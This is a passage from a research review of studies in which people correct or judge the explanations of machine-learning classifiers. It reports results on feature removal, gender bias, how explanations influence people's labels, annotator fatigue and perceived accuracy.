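One test had more than two classes. Networks trained on only 100 reviews sorted product reviews into four categories, and the researchers ranked the networks' features by the workers' answers. Switching off the top third of the features lowered macro-F1 from 0.829 to 0.744, compared with 0.785 for the middle third and 0.821 for the bottom third. The workers could evidently tell more useful features from less useful ones, but removing those they rated worst did not improve the classifier. With restaurant reviews in two classes, removing the bottom third raised macro-F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, which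 is well within the variation between training runs.

The benefit was clearer when the training data contained false cues. From messages about atheism and Christianity, the networks had learned to associate names such as "Keith" and "Gregg" with atheism. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects, where the names did not help.

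#### When corrections do harm

Crowdworkers also made one set of classifiers more biased. These networks detected abusive posts, and the data were known for leading classifiers to label harmless posts about women as abusive. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured the bias by comparing false-positive rates (the share of harmless posts that a network calls abusive):

bias = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

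FPR is the rate for all posts, and the other two are the rates for posts that mention men or women. The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class, but their choices still raised the bias from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the workers' answers left these features switched on. One annotator who switched off every feature involving gendered words reduced the bias to 0.205, but macro-F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743.

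By contrast, the workers' choices reduced the same measure from 0.250 to 0.163 on biographies of surgeons and nurses. A majority vote among ten people protects against individual mistakes, but not against a mistake that most of them make.

People's corrections also depend on how faithfully the explanations describe the model. In an extra experiment with recurrent networks and restaurant reviews, switching off the features that workers had rated highest barely changed macro-F1 (0.799 to 0.798), while switching off the middle third lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the word clouds did not describe these features accurately. If so, the workers were judging phrases that had little to do with how the networks classified reviews.

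#### Corrections about combinations of words

A person may object to a word only in a certain context. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a 2021 method by Yao and others that lets people express such objections as rules. Under one rule for a hate-speech classifier, if "dumb" comes directly before a hateful word, both words and their combination should count for more. An editor could use a similar rule to object to "gold" in document 9 only where it follows "Forrest", without reducing the word's weight in reports about the metal. Writing such a rule takes more expertise than crossing out a word.

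### Does the explanation influence the correction?

Explanations can't change a simulated annotator's gold standard, which is fixed in advance, but they may influence people. In the email experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues compared the words people named with the three words the classifier relied on most. With the poor classifier, 28% of the words named by people who had seen the explanation were also the classifier's, compared with 21% for people who had not. With the good classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%. The explanations therefore seem to have raised agreement by 7 and 12 percentage points. This supports Mohseni and Ragan's decision to hide explanations from the people who mark a gold standard.

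Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found a similar influence on labels. Thirty-six crowdworkers judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, using short profiles of details such as age, education and occupation rather than text. A logistic regression classifier chose the profiles by uncertainty sampling and was retrained after every answer. Each worker labelled 20 profiles for a classifier that had just started learning and 20 for one already trained on about 200.

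A third of the workers saw only the profile, a third also saw the predicted income, and a third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it. The table gives the percentages for the early classifier, then for the late one:

| What the worker saw | Agreed with the classifier | Gave the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 55.0, 47.9 | 66.7, 54.2 |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3, 55.8 | 62.1, 58.8 |
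| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9, 60.0 | 63.3, 55.0 |

Workers who saw explanations agreed with the classifier significantly more often than those who saw only profiles. The group that saw predictions without explanations did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the explanations rather than the predictions. Neither the workers' accuracy nor the classifier's improvement differed significantly between the groups, but with 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm.

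The workers also rated the explanations and gave lower ratings when the prediction was wrong. A classifier could therefore have learned from these ratings, but Ghai and colleagues retrained theirs only on the labels.

#### The order of right and wrong explanations

Earlier mistakes could also affect how people treat later explanations. A 2021 experiment by Nourani and others found that people who first saw a system make correct decisions relied on it too much afterwards. But those people could not correct the system, so *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested a task closer to correcting explanations.

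The 713 participants looked at blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. There was no real classifier. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 photos, 60% of them with a correct box. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%.

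The order in which participants saw the errors made little difference. On difficult photos with a wrong box, participants' final box overlapped with the wrong one by 0.19 on average if they saw most of the errors early, and by 0.24 in the other two groups. Seeing many mistakes at the start apparently made people slightly more sceptical. In the second experiment, participants completed two sessions with a pretend update in between, and the quality of the first session did not affect how much they agreed with the boxes in the second. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to explanation correction.

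People's final boxes were less accurate when the original box was wrong. In the first experiment, these boxes covered 69% of the face's true area, compared with 80% when the original was right. Part of this gap comes from the task, because confirming a correct box automatically scored 100%, while moving a wrong one meant placing it by hand on a blurred photo. The rest may reflect the influence of a bad explanation.

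People have more reason to accept a classifier's choice of important words than a misplaced box around a face. They can see that the box is wrong, but a document has no single correct list of reasons, so they may be unsure whether a word like "consortium" matters.

### Difficult documents, missed words and fatigue

Uncertainty sampling picks cases that are hard for the classifier, and these can be hard for people too. In the income task, people labelled between 54% and 59% of the late classifier's profiles correctly, hardly better than guessing between two answers. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, got only 75% right.

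The emails were much easier to label. People identified the sport correctly in at least 91% of cases and were unsure in most of the rest. News reports are probably closer in difficulty to the emails than to the income profiles, but a report that could fit either of two of Reuters' 52 classes could be hard even for an editor to label.

People also leave corrections unfinished. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, they usually comment on the few features that surprise them most and ignore the others. For example, one worker in the income task asked "how is divorce a positive thing". Incomplete corrections are a particular problem for CAIPI, because they make its counterexamples work poorly.

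The survey also reports that people, especially those without training, are bad at correcting weights by specific amounts. SemanticPush needs a number for the importance of each topic it raises. The simulated annotator took this number from a regression. A version for real users would probably have to ask them only whether a topic should count for more or less, and get the number from somewhere else.

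Asking several people helps with missed words, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend relying on collective feedback and letting people revise it before the classifier learns from it. But people often disagree about which words matter, as they did when marking hate-speech posts, and extra annotators make each round more expensive.

These experiments were short, with 20 to 90 items per person, and none measured whether corrections get worse as people tire. The email sessions took about 23 minutes for 20 emails, including the questionnaires. At that pace, the 200 rounds that Kiefer and colleagues simulated would take nearly four hours. Ghai and colleagues mention earlier research in which people teaching a robot found constant questions annoying and lost track of what they were teaching it.

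### Can people tell whether the classifier is improving?

People who correct a classifier must decide when to stop, and may also judge whether their corrections worked. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how giving feedback affects these judgements. Their systems never learned from the feedback, so any change people noticed was imaginary.

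#### Textbook passages

In the first text experiment, 144 crowdworkers reviewed passages from history and computer science textbooks. A naive Bayes classifier had predicted the subject of each passage, and people saw the five words that had contributed most to the prediction. The researchers had deliberately made "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" count as evidence for history. There were three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier classified 80% of them correctly in every round.

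One group gave no feedback, and the researchers told them only that they were checking the system's output. A second group corrected the predicted subject and rated the words. A third group did the same and also edited the list of words and put it in order. The last two groups waited 45 seconds between rounds while the system supposedly learned from them.

On average, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose with each round. The type of feedback had no significant effect on these estimates, on trust, or on how relevant the words seemed. People who gave no feedback saw the same improvement, so editing the explanations can't have caused the rise.

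Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 students and varied the order of the rounds, because the passages in the later rounds might have been easier to accept. The students again gave higher estimates in the last round than in the first, and by the end they also rated the words as more relevant, although the explanations had not improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually adjusted their idea of the task to fit the system's reasoning.

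When the same people correct and rate explanations, their ratings can rise because they have grown used to what they are rating. If an editor's average rating of the word lists rises from 3.0 out of 5 in the first round to 3.6 in the last, some or all of that rise could come from familiarity. To separate this effect from real improvement, an experimenter would need a second group of editors whose corrections the classifier ignored, or ratings from people who saw the lists in random order.

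#### Faces in photos

The image experiment had the opposite result. In three rounds of 30 photos, 107 crowdworkers reviewed boxes supposedly drawn by a face detector. The detector was right 80% of the time. Some only said whether the result was correct, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system was learning from them.

Estimates of accuracy fell between the first and last rounds. People who had corrected the boxes viewed the system's changes more negatively than those who had only judged the boxes. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. According to the paper's abstract, giving corrections lowered trust, but the trust questionnaire in this experiment showed no significant effect. The finding of lower trust comes from the same researchers' 2020 study, which used the same task and supplied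 part of the data.

Honeycutt and colleagues think text and images differ because the feedback on text is more subjective. A box around a tree is clearly a mistake, and correcting it draws attention to the system's failures. Choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that the text system also explained its decisions much more than the boxes did.

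#### When there is something to notice

People can recognise real differences between classifiers in some conditions. In the income task, the late classifier was more accurate than the early one (about 80% compared with about 50% before the workers' labels). Workers who saw explanations trusted the late classifier more, rating it 2.99 out of 5 and the early one 2.42. Workers who saw only profiles did not, rating the late one 3.00 and the early one 3.14.

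Teso and Kersting found a similar effect in a questionnaire that they gave to 17 students. The students watched a program learn to classify black-and-white images of nine pixels. They knew the rule, which was that an image is positive if its two top corners are white, but they did not correct anything. Each of three sessions had the same five images and predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Only the explanations, which highlighted two pixels, were different. These are the shares of students who said yes afterwards:

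| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |

The students' opinions changed in the right direction, but there were only 17 students, so 65% is just 11 people. The task was also about as easy as possible, with a known rule and two pixels to check. With word lists, people can much more easily convince themselves that they see an improvement.

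#### Trust and frustration

Explanations of a bad classifier can discourage people before they have had time to improve it. With the poor email classifier, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while the chance to give feedback did the opposite. With the good classifier, neither affected frustration significantly. Active learning starts with a poor classifier, so people are likely to be most frustrated in the first rounds.

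Many people also expected the classifier to improve even if they had given no feedback. The researchers showed them an email that the poor classifier had mislabeled and asked how the classifier would label it now. Of those who had given feedback, 82% expected the correct label, as did 53% of those who had given none.

### What the experiments measured

Most of these experiments measured accuracy or opinion:

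| Experiment | Task | Did the classifier learn from people? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Newsgroup messages | Yes, from marked words | Performance on other texts |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Emails, two classes | Yes, after the session | Accuracy and opinion |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Several text collections, two or four classes | Yes, from judgements of features | F1 and gender bias |
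| Ghai and colleagues | Income profiles, two classes | Yes, but only from labels | Accuracy, agreement and opinion |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Faces in blurred photos | No | Accuracy of corrections, agreement and opinion |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | Textbook passages in two classes, faces in photos | No | Opinion |
| Teso and Kersting, questionnaire | Images of nine pixels, two classes | People gave no corrections | Opinion |

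None of these studies scored a text classifier's explanations before and after it learned from people's corrections. The closest evidence is the relevance ratings from the textbook experiments, which rose without any learning. The email data could support a first test, because the researchers have the words each person named and the resulting classifier. Raising a word's weight makes it more likely to appear in an explanation, so the explanations would almost automatically agree better with the words that person named. A fairer score would use new emails and words marked by other people who had never seen the classifier's explanations.
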